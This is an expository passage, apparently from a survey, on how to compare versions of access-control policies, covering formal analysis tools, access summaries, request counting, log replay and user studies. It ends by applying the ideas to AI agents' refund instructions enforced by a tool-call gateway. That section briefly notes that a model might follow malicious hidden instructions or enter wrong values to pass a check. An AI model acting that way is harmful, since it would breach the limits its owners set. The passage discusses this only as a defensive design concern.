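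Future edits to the policy itself are harder to cover. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (Gheorghiu, 2026) presents a method for proving properties that hold no matter what rules people add later. The method assumes that nobody removes a rule, so an edit that deletes or rewrites one can invalidate the guarantee.

### When an environment constraint is false

All these changes matter for environment constraints, because an assumption that was true when written may later become false. A false constraint is more dangerous than a missing one because it excludes requests that can occur, so the result omits real changes with no sign that they are missing. A missing constraint only adds impossible changes to the result, as with AWS's bucket-listing action.

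Dougherty and colleagues give an example in which this matters. The old rule lets reviewers read a paper's scores during the meeting if they have reviewed the paper, and the new rule lets them do so if the paper is assigned to them.

| Reviewer | Old rule | New rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned, has reviewed | permit | permit |
| Assigned, has not reviewed | not applicable | **permit** |
| Not assigned, has reviewed | permit | **not applicable** |
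| Not assigned, has not reviewed | not applicable | not applicable |

If only assigned reviewers can have submitted a review, the third row is impossible and the new rule is more permissive. But if the chair withdraws an assignment after the review has arrived, that reviewer loses access to the scores, and the correct verdict is "incomparable". Someone checking the edit can find such cases by running the comparison again without the assumption and looking for changes that didn't appear in the first run.

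How the system enforces a constraint also matters. The bank's system checks that nobody is both a loan officer and a cashier whenever it assigns a role. Jayaraman and colleagues describe a company where an accountant can join the finance role only if they are not in the audit role, but the rule for joining audit has no such condition. An administrator can therefore remove Bob from audit, add him to finance and then put him back in audit. A comparison that excluded people with both roles would then omit Bob's requests.

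## Presenting the difference to a person

A comparison is useful only if the person approving the edit understands the result. A change set can be far too long to list, so a tool must show something shorter, such as a few examples, a summary of who has access, a count of requests or the rule responsible.

### Example scenarios

The 2005 version of Margrave printed rows of ones and zeros. Its successor returns scenarios, small made-up situations that answer the user's question, such as one reviewer, one paper and the facts that connect them. A question can refer to several policies at once, as the thesis *Margrave* (2010) explains, so a user can ask where two versions differ and get an exhaustive list of scenarios without stating any formal property.

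Dougherty (2012), in *Margrave*, applies this to the conference software from the previous section. An edit replaces the conflict-of-interest policy with the assignment policy, and the comparison shows three kinds of change.

| Action | Access | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submit a review | lost | review phase, no conflict, no assignment |
| Submit a review | gained | review phase, conflict, assignment |
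| Read scores | gained | meeting phase, review submitted, conflict |

The second row depends on people as well as software, because it can occur only if the chair assigns a paper to someone with a conflict of interest.

Each row covers a huge number of scenarios, since the conference might have one paper or a thousand. Dougherty's informal principle is to leave out unnecessary entities and gratuitous facts. To make this exact, write $R(a,b)$ for a fact that links two entities, such as "$a$ has submitted a review of $b$". Scenario $M$ comes before scenario $N$ if some function $h$ matches each entity in $M$ to one in $N$ so that, for every kind of fact $R$,

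$$R(a,b) \text{ holds in } M \;\Rightarrow\; R(h(a),h(b)) \text{ holds in } N$$

In other words, everything true in $M$ is also true in $N$, perhaps along with other things. An experimental version of Margrave builds scenarios that are minimal in this ordering. For the last row of the table, the minimal scenario has one reviewer and one paper. It takes place during the meeting, and the reviewer has submitted a review and has a conflict.

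A reader can't tell whether a fact's absence from a scenario matters. This scenario contains no assignment, but adding one would make no difference, because the reviewer gains access to the scores either way. The minimal scenario for the first row also contains no assignment, but there the absence matters, because a reviewer with an assignment would keep the right to submit a review. Margrave's older output avoids this problem by marking irrelevant variables with dashes.

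The list is also exhaustive only up to a certain size of scenario, which the user generally has to set. A change that needs three reviewers, for example, won't show up in a search limited to two entities. For some questions, however, Margrave can compute a sufficient size itself. The simplest have the form "there are $n$ things such that a certain condition holds for all things". If any scenario satisfies such a question, so does one with at most $n$ things, because a condition that holds for all things still holds when everything except those $n$ is removed. Dougherty reports that a wide range of policy questions belong to a broader class for which Margrave can compute such limits.

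*CompoSAT* (Porncharoenwase, Nelson and Krishnamurthi, 2018) explores choosing examples by how much of a specification they cover, as an alternative to minimality.

### Summaries of who has access

An example shows that a decision changed, but not how far the change extends. AWS's Access Analyzer instead lists short statements, called findings, that together cover everyone who has access. In 2020, Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, described how it produces them. Their example is a policy with three statements:

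1. Allow requests from network A or network B.
2. Allow requests from organisation 2.
3. Deny requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1.

The policy mentions two networks and two organisations. It treats all other networks alike and all other organisations alike, so nine combinations describe it completely.

| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
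| Network A | access | access | access |
| Network B | access | no access | no access |
| Any other network | no access | access | no access |

A tool could list the five combinations that have access, but the first row needs only one statement, "network A". The algorithm finds such statements by starting with the broadest one possible and narrowing it only when necessary:

1. Start with the statement "everyone has access".
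2. Use Zelkova to check whether the policy permits any request that fits this statement but none of the narrower ones.
3. If it does, keep the statement as a finding.
4. If it doesn't, replace the statement with those one step narrower, leaving out any that a finding already covers.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the broadest remaining statement, until none remain.

In the example, the requests that fit "everyone" but nothing narrower are those from other organisations on other networks. The policy refuses them, so the algorithm next tries "network A", "network B", "organisation 1" and "organisation 2". It keeps "network A" because other organisations have access from that network, and "organisation 2" because it has access from other networks. It rejects "network B" and "organisation 1", then tries and keeps "network B and organisation 1", the only narrower statement not yet covered. The algorithm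 has then reduced the policy's nine combinations to three findings in six checks.

Backes and colleagues prove that the findings cover every request the policy permits. A reader can therefore judge the findings one at a time, and if each is acceptable, so is the policy. They also prove that no finding is superfluous and that each one includes a permitted request that no narrower statement would include. However, a finding can include requests that the policy refuses. For example, the finding "Organisation 2" includes that organisation's requests from network B.

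To test the algorithm, the researchers took a random sample of 1,387 policies in use and kept the 165 with at least 10 possible findings, since the other 88% were too simple to need much summarising. The algorithm returned at most a fifth of the possible findings for 64% of the 165, and at most half for 85%. It took less than 0.43 seconds per finding on every policy but one, which took 2.3 seconds. Even so, a fifth of a very long list may be more than a person wants to read.

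Users of Access Analyzer archive findings about access they intended, and the service marks a finding as resolved if it no longer applies after an edit. Access Analyzer can also preview a proposed edit by showing which findings would be new, changed or resolved.

Comparing findings can miss a change in access, though. Suppose someone edits the third statement of the example so that it exempts organisation 2 as well as organisation 1. Organisation 2 can now connect from network B, which it couldn't do before. But the algorithm returns the same three findings for the new policy, because "organisation 2" already covered these requests. The findings are still adequate for reviewing who has access, since anyone who accepted the "organisation 2" finding had arguably accepted its access from every network, but they don't show what the edit changed.

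A better method would be to summarise the difference itself. The algorithm only needs to check whether a formula admits certain requests, so it could work on $P_{new} \land \lnot P_{old}$ just as well as on a single policy. For this edit, it would return one finding, "network B and organisation 2". Running it on $P_{old} \land \lnot P_{new}$ would summarise lost access.

### Counting requests

The verdict "more permissive" applies equally to an edit that admits one more user and to one that admits a thousand. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, present a tool, Quacky, that measures the size of the difference. It computes

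$$|P_{new} \land \lnot P_{old}| \qquad\text{and}\qquad |P_{old} \land \lnot P_{new}|$$

where the bars stand for the number of requests that satisfy the formula, so the first number measures gained access and the second lost access.

Because resource names can be almost any length, the user must set a maximum. Quacky turns the formula into an automaton, a graph whose paths spell out the names that satisfy it, and counts the paths up to that length. In one test, a policy allowed two actions on a resource called "bar" and on every resource whose name begins with "foo". The shortest names have 16 characters, including the standard prefix that AWS puts before every name.

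| Maximum length | Requests permitted |
| --- | --- |
| 16 | 4 |
| 17 | 516 |
| 18 | about 130,000 |
| 21 | about 2.2 trillion |

For maximum lengths of 18 and above, a solver that listed the requests one by one had found fewer than 3,500 after 20 minutes, while Quacky finished within a second. But the policy is the same in every row, so the count depends mainly on the maximum length the user chose.

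To imitate careless edits, Eiers and colleagues made 546 altered versions of 29 policies from AWS's user forums, for example by removing a condition or replacing a list of actions with a wildcard. Their results add up to 308 versions that were more permissive than the original, 50 that were less permissive, 156 that were equivalent and 32 that were incomparable. Each policy's average comparison time was between 0.7 seconds and almost three minutes. For the more permissive versions, the average number of newly allowed requests ranged from about 50 for some policies to about $2^{2379}$ for another.

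Their main argument for counting comes from a real mistake. In December 2021, AWS edited the policy for its automated support systems and accidentally allowed them to fetch stored files. A bot published the change, several people raised concerns, and AWS removed the permission. Quacky gives these counts for simplified versions of the policy, with names of up to 100 characters:

| Version | Actions | Requests |
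| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 24 | $4.09 \times 10^{138}$ |
| With the mistake | 47 | $2.22 \times 10^{205}$ |
| Corrected | 46 | $1.78 \times 10^{205}$ |

If AWS had instead removed a less sensitive action, such as viewing the description of a job, the count would have stayed at $2.22 \times 10^{205}$. Eiers and colleagues conclude that counting shows how much the dangerous action matters. They describe its effect as almost an order of magnitude, but by their own figures it adds only about 25%. The corrected policy still permits more than $10^{66}$ times as many requests as the original, so someone watching the total would have seen an enormous increase even without the mistake.

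The count of requests may not reflect harm, because it includes every resource name that could exist and gives each request the same weight. Permission to read anything in an empty folder adds a huge number of requests, while permission to delete one payroll file adds only one. Eiers and colleagues point out that if an organisation supplies a list of its actual resources, Quacky can count only those. This excludes files that don't exist, but it still gives the payroll file the same weight as any other.

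Counting actions is more informative, because AWS publishes a fixed list of them. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quacky*, made 64 altered versions of one policy. Four were equivalent to the original, and the other 60 were more permissive, allowing between 2 and 22 additional actions. A reviewer could use these numbers to decide which edits to examine first, but would still need to see which actions each edit added.

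A count can also expose a mistake if the policy's author knows what it should be. One policy from the forums was meant to admit a few specific users, but one of the user IDs it listed ended in a wildcard. Counting IDs of up to 20 characters, Quacky found that the policy admitted about 84 billion with that entry and 2 without it.

### When the number of addresses matters

AWS counts IP addresses in a feature that stops customers from accidentally making their storage public. A policy may limit access to certain addresses, and AWS has to decide how many amount to public access. D’Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain why this is difficult in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*. One company may own a block of $2^{24}$ addresses, about 16.8 million, so a policy that admits millions of addresses may still be private. But a policy that lists hundreds of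 such blocks can admit the entire internet. After talking to customers, AWS decided to treat a policy as public if it admits more than $2^{24}$ addresses.

Most of Zelkova's solvers cannot count solutions, so the method divides the addresses into groups that the policy treats alike. It calculates the size of each group and uses a solver to test one address from it. In the paper's example, one statement allows Alice access from addresses beginning with 14 or 15, another allows Bob access from addresses beginning with 20 or 21, and a third denies everyone access from addresses beginning with 14.

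| Addresses beginning with | Number | Access? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | $2^{24}$ | no |
| 15 | $2^{24}$ | yes |
| 20 or 21 | $2^{25}$ | yes |

The total is $2^{24} + 2^{25}$, or about 50 million, so the policy counts as public. (Zelkova first removes any statement that admits only a specific AWS account, since it doesn't matter how many addresses the account's owner might use.)

The researchers tested two versions of this method on 700,000 policies. The more reliable one exceeded the three-second limit on only seven. They reject Quacky as too slow, citing an average of more than 100 seconds for policies on one AWS service. That figure appears to exclude Quacky's main speed-up, which reduced the average to about 10 seconds, but this would still exceed the limit.

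The count matters here because there are only $2^{32}$ IPv4 addresses and the threshold has a practical meaning. But it measures only how widely a policy opens access, not who gets it. If an edit replaced a company's own address block with a stranger's block of the same size, the count would stay the same.

### The rule responsible

Someone who knows that an edit removed access still needs to find out why. CheckNoNewAccess returns a statement that causes new access, and the later version of Margrave lets a user ask which firewall rule dropped a packet. In *A White-Box Policy Analysis and its Efficient Implementation*, Balasubramaniam and Fong (2013) propose a more general query, Decision in Context. The user specifies a policy, one of its parts (such as a rule) and a set of decisions. A request satisfies the query if the policy evaluates that part when deciding the request, and the part returns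 one of those decisions.

To examine an edit, a reviewer first checks whether the policy now evaluates a part for more or fewer requests, and then whether the part's own decisions have changed. The clinic's edit, under first-applicable, puts the new prohibition at the top and leaves the text of rule 1, which permits nurses to read all records, unchanged. The old policy evaluated rule 1 for all eight requests because it came first. The new policy evaluates it only for the four requests about open records, because the prohibition has already decided the others. The reviewer can then search for a request that rule 1 used to permit but that no longer reaches it. The only one is a nurse's request to read a sealed record.

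Decision in Context can even find changes that leave every decision the same. Balasubramaniam and Fong discuss a hospital policy that combines four parts under first-applicable: ordinary permissions, ordinary prohibitions, planned exceptions and an emergency rule that permits everything but triggers logging and a manual audit. If an edit accidentally deletes an ordinary permission, the affected requests may fall through to the emergency rule, which also permits them. The change set is then empty, but staff trigger an audit whenever they do this routine work. A query can find requests that the ordinary permissions used to permit and that now reach the emergency rule.

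The query can also produce distracting results. Under deny-overrides, evaluation stops as soon as one rule returns deny, so moving a rule within the file can change which requests reach it without changing any decision. The query is useful for explaining a change or testing a specific worry, like the one about emergency access, but it doesn't replace the change set.

### How people use this output

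Most experiments on how people use this kind of output involve logical specifications other than access policies. In 2017, Danas, Nelson and colleagues tested more than 60 students in an advanced logic course at Brown University (*User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*). In one task, students examined a method for freeing memory that fails when memory cells refer to each other in a loop, and had to write a rule forbidding all such loops. The tool showed 35 students minimal counterexamples and 25 students maximal ones, which contain as many facts as possible.

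In the minimal group, 28 of 35 students gave up on this output and switched back to the tool's usual, arbitrary examples, as did 10 of 25 in the maximal group. Of the seven who stayed with minimal counterexamples, three wrote a correct rule and three forbade only cells that refer to themselves, the simplest kind of loop and the one that minimal counterexamples emphasise. Of the 15 who stayed with maximal ones, two wrote a correct rule. The groups that stayed are too small and self-selected to show which output is better, but the number of students who switched suggests that the shortest example may not be the clearest. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* also reports crowd-sourced experiments in which minimal counterexamples helped in some cases and did harm in others.

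Danas and colleagues also tested two ways of highlighting the statements responsible for a result. The broader one marks a set of statements that together rule something out in every possible situation, while the narrower one marks only those that rule it out in the example on screen. Students had to repair a specification that wrongly excluded a cat from a club.

| Repair chosen | Broader highlighting (28 students) | Narrower highlighting (35 students) |
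| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 22 | 23 |
| Breaks an earlier definition | 0 | 6 |
| Breaks the rule against befriending oneself | 1 | 0 |
| None | 5 | 6 |

The researchers suspect that the additional highlighting made students think about the specification as a whole.

In a simpler task, online workers read rules in plain English and picked the one that forbade a certain situation. With the narrower highlighting, 54% chose correctly for an address book and 73% for a grade book, compared with 18% and 43% with the broader highlighting. These results exclude the roughly 40% of workers who did worst in training. Even so, 46% of those who saw the narrower highlighting for the address book chose the wrong rule, although it marked only the right one. Highlighting a single statement, as AWS's policy editor does, may therefore help people find a cause, but it doesn't ensure that they recognise it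 or repair it safely.

Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, tested whether people understand a set of rules better if they also see what the rules forbid. They recruited 848 people online, then excluded those who seemed inattentive. Participants saw example situations, such as a dinner party of fictional creatures, but not the rules behind them. The seven displays varied in how many examples appeared at once and whether some were forbidden. Participants then sorted eight new situations into valid and invalid, and tried to pick the four real rules from a list of eight.

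Showing several permitted examples at once made no clear difference. Including forbidden ones appeared to help, but the evidence is modest. The choice of display had a statistically significant effect on participants' first attempt at sorting in two simple puzzles, but not in a more complex one about space travel. It had no significant effect on identifying the rules in any of the three. These tests compare all seven displays together, so they don't isolate the effect of forbidden examples.

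Dyer and colleagues also listened to seven students think aloud as they worked. When the students saw a forbidden example, they guessed which rule it broke and checked the guess against permitted examples. In a larger puzzle, there were too many possible guesses for this to work reliably, but carefully chosen pairs of permitted and forbidden examples could help.

For a policy edit, a similar pair might be a request whose decision changed and an almost identical one whose decision did not. For the clinic's edit under deny-overrides, a tool could show a nurse losing access to a sealed record beside a nurse keeping access to an open one. The pair would show where the change stops, which a single counterexample cannot do.

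Vatsa, Hall and Eiers tested people reading policy changes, but their study compared a summary only with the raw policy files, not with example requests, counts or the rule responsible for the change. Neither Danas and colleagues nor Dyer and colleagues tested people on this task.

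## Testing and replaying requests under both versions

Most of the tools described so far compute the change set from the policies. A reviewer can instead run a selection of requests through both versions and compare the decisions. This needs only a program that can decide requests, so it works even for policies that no analysis tool can translate. If both runs use the same data, any difference in the decisions is real. But the method is not sound, because the reviewer may not have tried the requests whose decisions changed. The result therefore depends heavily on where the requests come from.

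### Generating requests from the rules

Cirg, the test generator built by Martin and Xie, deliberately makes two different versions of a policy, passes them to Margrave and keeps the requests on which they differ as tests. It does this for each rule in turn, in one of two ways:

- "One-to-empty" compares a policy containing only that rule with an empty policy that gives the opposite decision on everything.
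- "All-to-negate-one" compares the full policy with a copy in which that rule has the opposite effect.

Suppose the clinic's new policy uses first-applicable, with the prohibition on sealed records at the top. For the rule that permits nurses to read all records, one-to-empty produces two requests: a nurse reads an open record, and a nurse reads a sealed one. But in the full policy, the prohibition decides the second request, so it doesn't test the nurses' rule. All-to-negate-one produces only the request about the open record.

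Martin and Xie tried both methods on five policies and compared the results with those from 50 random requests. The table shows what share of each policy's rules the requests exercised. Two of the policies come from Fedora, software for managing digital collections, and one from Archon, a physics library.

| Policy | Rules | Random | One-to-empty | All-to-negate-one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
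| Conference | 15 | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Fedora, default | 13 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fedora, modified | 12 | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Continue | 298 | 5% | 69% | did not finish |
| Archon | 21 | 0% | 5% | did not finish |

One-to-empty does not account for how rules interact, so the 170 requests it generated for Archon exercised a single rule. All-to-negate-one does account for interactions, but comparing two full versions for every rule took too long on the two hardest policies.

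The researchers also made 3,970 faulty copies of the policies and checked whether any request got a different decision from the faulty copy than from the original. On average, one-to-empty outperformed random requests by 34.1% and all-to-negate-one by 21.1%. All-to-negate-one finished only on the three policies where random requests had also exercised the most rules, so its lower figure doesn't show that it is worse.

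Cirg can shorten the list by discarding any request that exercises nothing new. This removed about 80% of the requests and reduced fault detection by only 2.5%, but it can discard the request that a reviewer needs. In the clinic's old policy, three requests exercise all three rules: a nurse reads an open record, a nurse writes one and a contractor reads one. The new policy under deny-overrides still permits all three, so these tests reveal no change, although nurses can no longer read sealed records. Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2018) found in *Automated Coverage-Based Testing of XACML* that exercising every rule is far from enough to reveal most defects. They got much better results with a stricter standard, which requires tests to show that each condition can affect the outcome by itself.

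### Reusing an application's own tests

Many applications already have tests that involve access decisions, but rerunning all of them after every policy edit can take a long time. Hwang, Xie and colleagues, in *Selection of Regression System Tests for Security Policy Evolution*, compared three ways of choosing which to rerun:

- **Mutation:** reverse each rule in turn, see which tests are affected, and later choose the tests linked to the edited rules.
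- **Coverage:** run the tests once, note which rules each test exercises, and again choose those linked to the edited rules.
- **Recorded requests:** run the tests once, record the requests that the application sends, and choose the tests whose requests get different decisions from the old and new policies.

Test selection based on mutation or coverage starts from the edited text, so it also selects tests when another rule overrides the edit and no decision changes. Selection based on recorded requests avoids this. The researchers made 5 to 25 random edits to the policies of three Java applications. Selection based on recorded requests chose the fewest tests, all of which detected a fault, and took less than 2 seconds on average, compared with 12 seconds for coverage and 70 for mutation.

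A short list of affected tests can be misleading, though. One of the applications, for online meetings, had 10 tests that exercised only 12% of its 106 rules. After 25 edits, recorded requests picked out an average of 1.1 tests, presumably because most edits were to rules that no test exercised.

### Replaying recent requests

According to Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies*, the simulator retrieves access attempts from the past 90 days and evaluates each one under the current policies and again with the proposed edit. It doesn't use the logged decisions because the policies may have changed since then. It also includes policies that a resource inherits from the folder or organisation above it, which CheckNoNewAccess would miss.

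The simulator lists every attempt whose outcome differs and marks the access as gained or revoked. It marks a change as "potentially" gained or revoked if it could determine only one of the two decisions. This happens, for example, when a permission depends on a condition, which the simulator cannot evaluate, or when the person running it isn't allowed to see who belongs to a group.

Google Cloud's *Test role changes with Policy Simulator* shows sample output in which a user would lose permission to update a project and might lose permission to view or list it. Each entry includes the date of the last recorded attempt. The output ends with eight removed permissions that the simulator couldn't test, including permission to read and delete stored files. Someone who read only the list of changes could easily miss these untested removals, which are the most serious part of the edit.

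A simulation fails if the project or organisation has more than 5,000 log entries for the 90 days. However, Google Cloud's command-line reference, *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access*, describes replaying the most recent 1,000 entries, which might cover only a few minutes in a busy project.

Google Cloud has a separate simulator for policies that deny access. It replays only each requester's latest attempt to use a permission on a resource, and it reports only lost access. The 90 days of attempts it covers can end up to 10 days before the simulation, so it may miss someone who started using a resource last week. It also compares the replayed result with the logged decision, so it can report a loss that a different deny policy caused.

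Uber built its own simulator after an accidental policy edit left Uber Eats customers unable to change their orders. The simulator uses 90 days of requests between services and 30 days of more detailed requests, and it stores each combination of requester, action and resource only once. This lets it produce a report in about 30 seconds. It cannot yet handle policies that depend on the values of other attributes, because those values may not be available during the simulation.

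Uber runs the simulation automatically only for edits that remove a permission, about 10% of the total, although it acknowledges that many of the other edits could grant too much access.

Replay is better at finding lost access than new access. Logs mostly record people using the access they have, since few people keep requesting things they know they can't have. If an edit opened the clinic's sealed records to contractors who had never tried to read them, a replay would find no change. Replay can also miss lost access that people seldom use. A task done once a year has about a one in four chance of falling within a given 90-day period.

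### How much recorded requests miss

In *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications*, Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues (2025) measured how many changes a replay finds. Their tool, ACtest, runs a copy of a web application under the old and new configurations. The copy can read the application's real files and database but cannot alter them. To save time, ACtest skips most of the work the application would do after deciding whether to grant access.

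The researchers made random changes to the configurations of five real systems, then replayed each system's logs.

| System | Changed requests | Found by replay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia (part of the site) | 930 | 79% |
| University course website | 303 | 80% |
| Research centre website | 710 | 15% |
| Research group website | 178 | 11% |
| Company web proxy | 4,861 | 0% |

The Wikipedia logs covered 18 years and the company's only 1.4 days. The course website did as well as Wikipedia with one year of logs, so duration was not the only factor. Its pages were about that year's classes, so people had recently visited most of them. The research centre and research group websites had many old pages that nobody had requested.

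ACtest can also generate every combination of the users, resources and actions that an administrator lists. This method found all the changes in all five systems, and took less than 10 minutes for each system except Wikipedia, which took 1.2 hours. The researchers changed access only to existing resources that the tool could list, which made a perfect score easier to achieve. The method would miss changes in access to files that don't exist yet, whereas Zelkova's formulas cover those too.

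Testing the whole application can still reveal problems that comparing policies would miss. The researchers compared 193 modified packages of popular web applications with the official versions and found 168 vulnerabilities. Maintainers have confirmed 54 of these and rejected eight reports as false alarms. In one case, someone had added two database files to a website, along with a rule to block files ending in ".sql". One of the new files ended in ".sql.gz", so anyone could download it and get the administrators' account details. The new rule only removed access, so a comparison of the two policies would return "less permissive". ACtest found the problem because it tested the new files as well as the rule.

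### Trying a policy without enforcing it

Some products let an administrator test a new policy on live requests. In Microsoft Entra, a service that manages sign-ins, "Conditional Access" policies determine whether a sign-in may proceed and what it requires, such as a second proof of identity. In "report-only" mode, Entra evaluates a policy at every sign-in and logs the result but doesn't enforce it.

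To test an edit, Microsoft recommends copying the policy, applying the changes to the copy, running the copy in report-only mode and comparing its results with those of the original, which stays in force. Microsoft's *Conditional Access insights and reporting* warns that switching the original to report-only mode would turn off its protection.

The log records one of four results for the trial policy:

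- "Success" means that the sign-in met the policy's requirements.
- "Failure" means that it did not.
- "Not applied" means that the policy did not cover this sign-in.
- "User action required" means that the policy would have asked the user to do something, such as confirm their identity on a phone.

Report-only mode doesn't prompt the user, so a result of "user action required" doesn't show whether that person would have got in. An administrator who counts these sign-ins as successes could lock out everyone who has not set up a second proof of identity.

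Microsoft keeps sign-in logs for seven days on its free plan and 30 days on its paid plans, though customers can export them to keep them longer. A reporting tool that uses exported logs can show results as numbers of users or sign-ins, for periods from 4 hours to 90 days.

A trial improves on replaying old requests because it evaluates the policy against the actual circumstances of each sign-in, such as the user's location and the state of their device. However, the administrator has to wait for enough people to sign in. Users may also notice the trial, since a policy that checks devices can repeatedly prompt Mac, iPhone and Android users to choose a security certificate.

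### Inferring changes from logs alone

An organisation may not have a usable copy of either version of its policy, particularly if its web server, application and database each apply their own rules. *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents P-DIFF, a tool that infers from access logs which rules a system follows and when they changed.

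P-DIFF sorts log entries into groups by attributes such as the user, the action or the folder, aiming for groups that each follow one rule. The usual way to learn such groups is to look for entries that all have the same decision. This fails if a rule changed partway through the log, because even a correct group then contains both permits and denials. P-DIFF instead puts each group's entries in order of time and counts how often the decision switches. With $y_i = 1$ if the system permitted request $i$ and $y_i = 0$ if it denied it, the count for $n$ requests is

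$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |y_{i+1}-y_i|$$

P-DIFF splits a group if doing so lowers the total count. Here are three possible logs for two files, A and B, in the same folder.

| Log entries in order | Switches if A and B stay together | Switches if P-DIFF separates them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A deny, B deny, A permit, B permit | 1 | 2 |
| A deny, A permit, B deny, B permit | 3 | 2 |
| A deny, B permit, A deny, B permit | 3 | 0 |

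In the top row, P-DIFF keeps the files together and infers that the whole folder opened at once. In the middle row, it separates them and infers that each file opened at a different time. The usual method cannot distinguish these two cases, because half the decisions are permits whether or not it separates the files. In the bottom row, P-DIFF separates the files and infers that they have different rules and that neither rule changed.

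Once it has learned the rules, P-DIFF checks each new log entry against them. By default it alerts administrators only when the system permits something it used to deny.

P-DIFF found 93 of 99 changes across five systems and raised 12 false alarms. The best evidence comes from Wikipedia, which keeps a history of the restrictions on each page. P-DIFF found all 25 changes there without a false alarm. The other four systems had no such history, so the evaluation combined real requests with invented policy changes and decisions. A separate test used 303 requests that a change had newly permitted, and P-DIFF identified the change responsible for 283 of them.

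Rarely used resources caused many of P-DIFF's errors. If the log records denied requests for two files in a folder, P-DIFF may infer that the whole folder is closed. When someone then opens a third file that was always public, P-DIFF reports a change that never happened. Replaying the requests under both versions would avoid this mistake. P-DIFF also can't warn anyone before an edit takes effect, because it detects new access only after someone has used it, and that person may be an attacker.

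### What 3,000 unchanged decisions establish

Suppose a reviewer replays 3,000 requests and every decision stays the same. The edit may still change the decisions for other requests, but we can calculate how common those requests could plausibly be.

Let $p$ be the share of requests whose decision changed. If the reviewer picks $n$ requests independently, the probability that none of them reveals a change is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ for which this probability is 5%:

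$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true share were any larger, the reviewer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no change. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

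For 3,000 requests, the bound is 0.1%. On a service that receives a million requests a day, that allows up to 1,000 changed decisions daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million requests with no changed decisions. The calculation doesn't depend on how the system reaches its decisions, so it also applies to systems without readable rules, such as AI models.

The bound depends on the requests being independent. If the 3,000 log entries come from 30 programs that each repeated one request 100 times, the reviewer has effectively tested 30 requests, and the bound is about 10%. Removing the duplicates, as Uber does, makes the replay faster, but the bound then applies to the share of distinct requests rather than the share of traffic.

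The bound also covers only the kind of request the reviewer sampled. A sample of weekday requests gives no bound for weekends, and a sample from current staff gives none for contractors who start next month. Even within the sampled kind, a small share of changed decisions can matter greatly. If one request in 2,000 at the clinic concerns a sealed record, an edit can block every such request and stay within the 0.1% bound.

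### One changed request among a million billion

An exhaustive comparison is far better at finding rare changes. If an edit changed the decision on one of the Continue policy's million billion combinations, a million random tests would have about a one in a billion chance of including that combination. Margrave would find the change unless an environment constraint excluded the combination, and an SMT solver could find it too.

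Neither tool can determine whether anyone will ever make that request, but logs give some evidence. A reviewer can compute the change set and then check which of its requests appear in the logs. An edit that removes access someone used last week will probably interrupt their work. If nobody has used the access for 90 days, removing it is probably safe, unless it is needed for yearly tasks or emergencies.

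When an edit grants new access, the absence of a request from the logs is much weaker evidence that the edit is safe. People had little reason to make requests that the old policy refused, but they may start once the new policy permits them.

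## Turning an AI instruction into rules that can be compared

People usually instruct AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, in ordinary language. For example, a shop owner might tell an agent that can issue refunds, "Refund up to $100 without asking me." If the owner later edits that instruction, someone has to turn both versions into formal rules before software can compute exactly which decisions the edit changes.

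### What an exact comparison needs

An exact comparison requires a defined set of requests, a fixed decision for each one, and an agreed meaning for the rules. An instruction to a language model provides none of these. Customers can phrase a request in too many ways to list, the model may respond differently to the same words, and it may not interpret the instruction as the owner intended.

To issue a refund, write a file or make a payment, an AI agent must make a tool call, which is a structured message containing the tool's name and a value for each input, such as an amount. The possible calls form a defined set of requests. If a separate program intercepts every call and applies fixed rules, each call gets a fixed decision, whatever the agent's reasons for making it.

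Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, includes such a program. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the program's full release in March 2026. A gateway checks each tool call that passes through it against rules written in Cedar, and blocks any call that no rule permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the rules belong outside the model because the model can make mistakes or follow malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads.

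However, the model supplies some of the values the gateway checks. One of AWS's sample rules denies refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which the model fills in. If the model enters the wrong date, the gateway may allow a forbidden refund, unless the refund tool looks up the date itself. Comparing two versions of this rule would give an exact result for the dates in the calls, but those may differ from the real order dates.

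Tool calls and a gateway therefore provide the requests and the decisions. The English sentence still needs an agreed meaning.

### Two readings of one amendment

Suppose the owner changes the instruction to "Refund up to $200 without asking me, except on orders older than 30 days." Let "permit" mean that the agent may pay without asking, and "deny" that it must ask first. The exception has two plausible readings:

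- **Broad exception:** on older orders, the agent must ask about every refund.
- **Narrow exception:** on older orders, the $200 limit does not apply, but the agent may still refund up to $100.

Write $a$ for the refund in dollars and $d$ for the order's age in days. Then

$$\text{old} = (a \le 100)$$

$$\text{broad} = (a \le 200) \land (d \le 30)$$

$$\text{narrow} = (a \le 100) \lor \big((a \le 200) \land (d \le 30)\big)$$

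| Refund | Order's age | Old | New, broad exception | New, narrow exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $100 | up to 30 days | permit | permit | permit |
| Up to $100 | over 30 days | permit | **deny** | permit |
| Over $100, up to $200 | up to 30 days | deny | **permit** | **permit** |
| Over $100, up to $200 | over 30 days | deny | deny | deny |
| Over $200 | any | deny | deny | deny |

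With the broad exception, the two versions are incomparable because the agent gains permission for refunds between $100 and $200 on recent orders but loses it for refunds up to $100 on older ones. With the narrow exception, the new version is more permissive.

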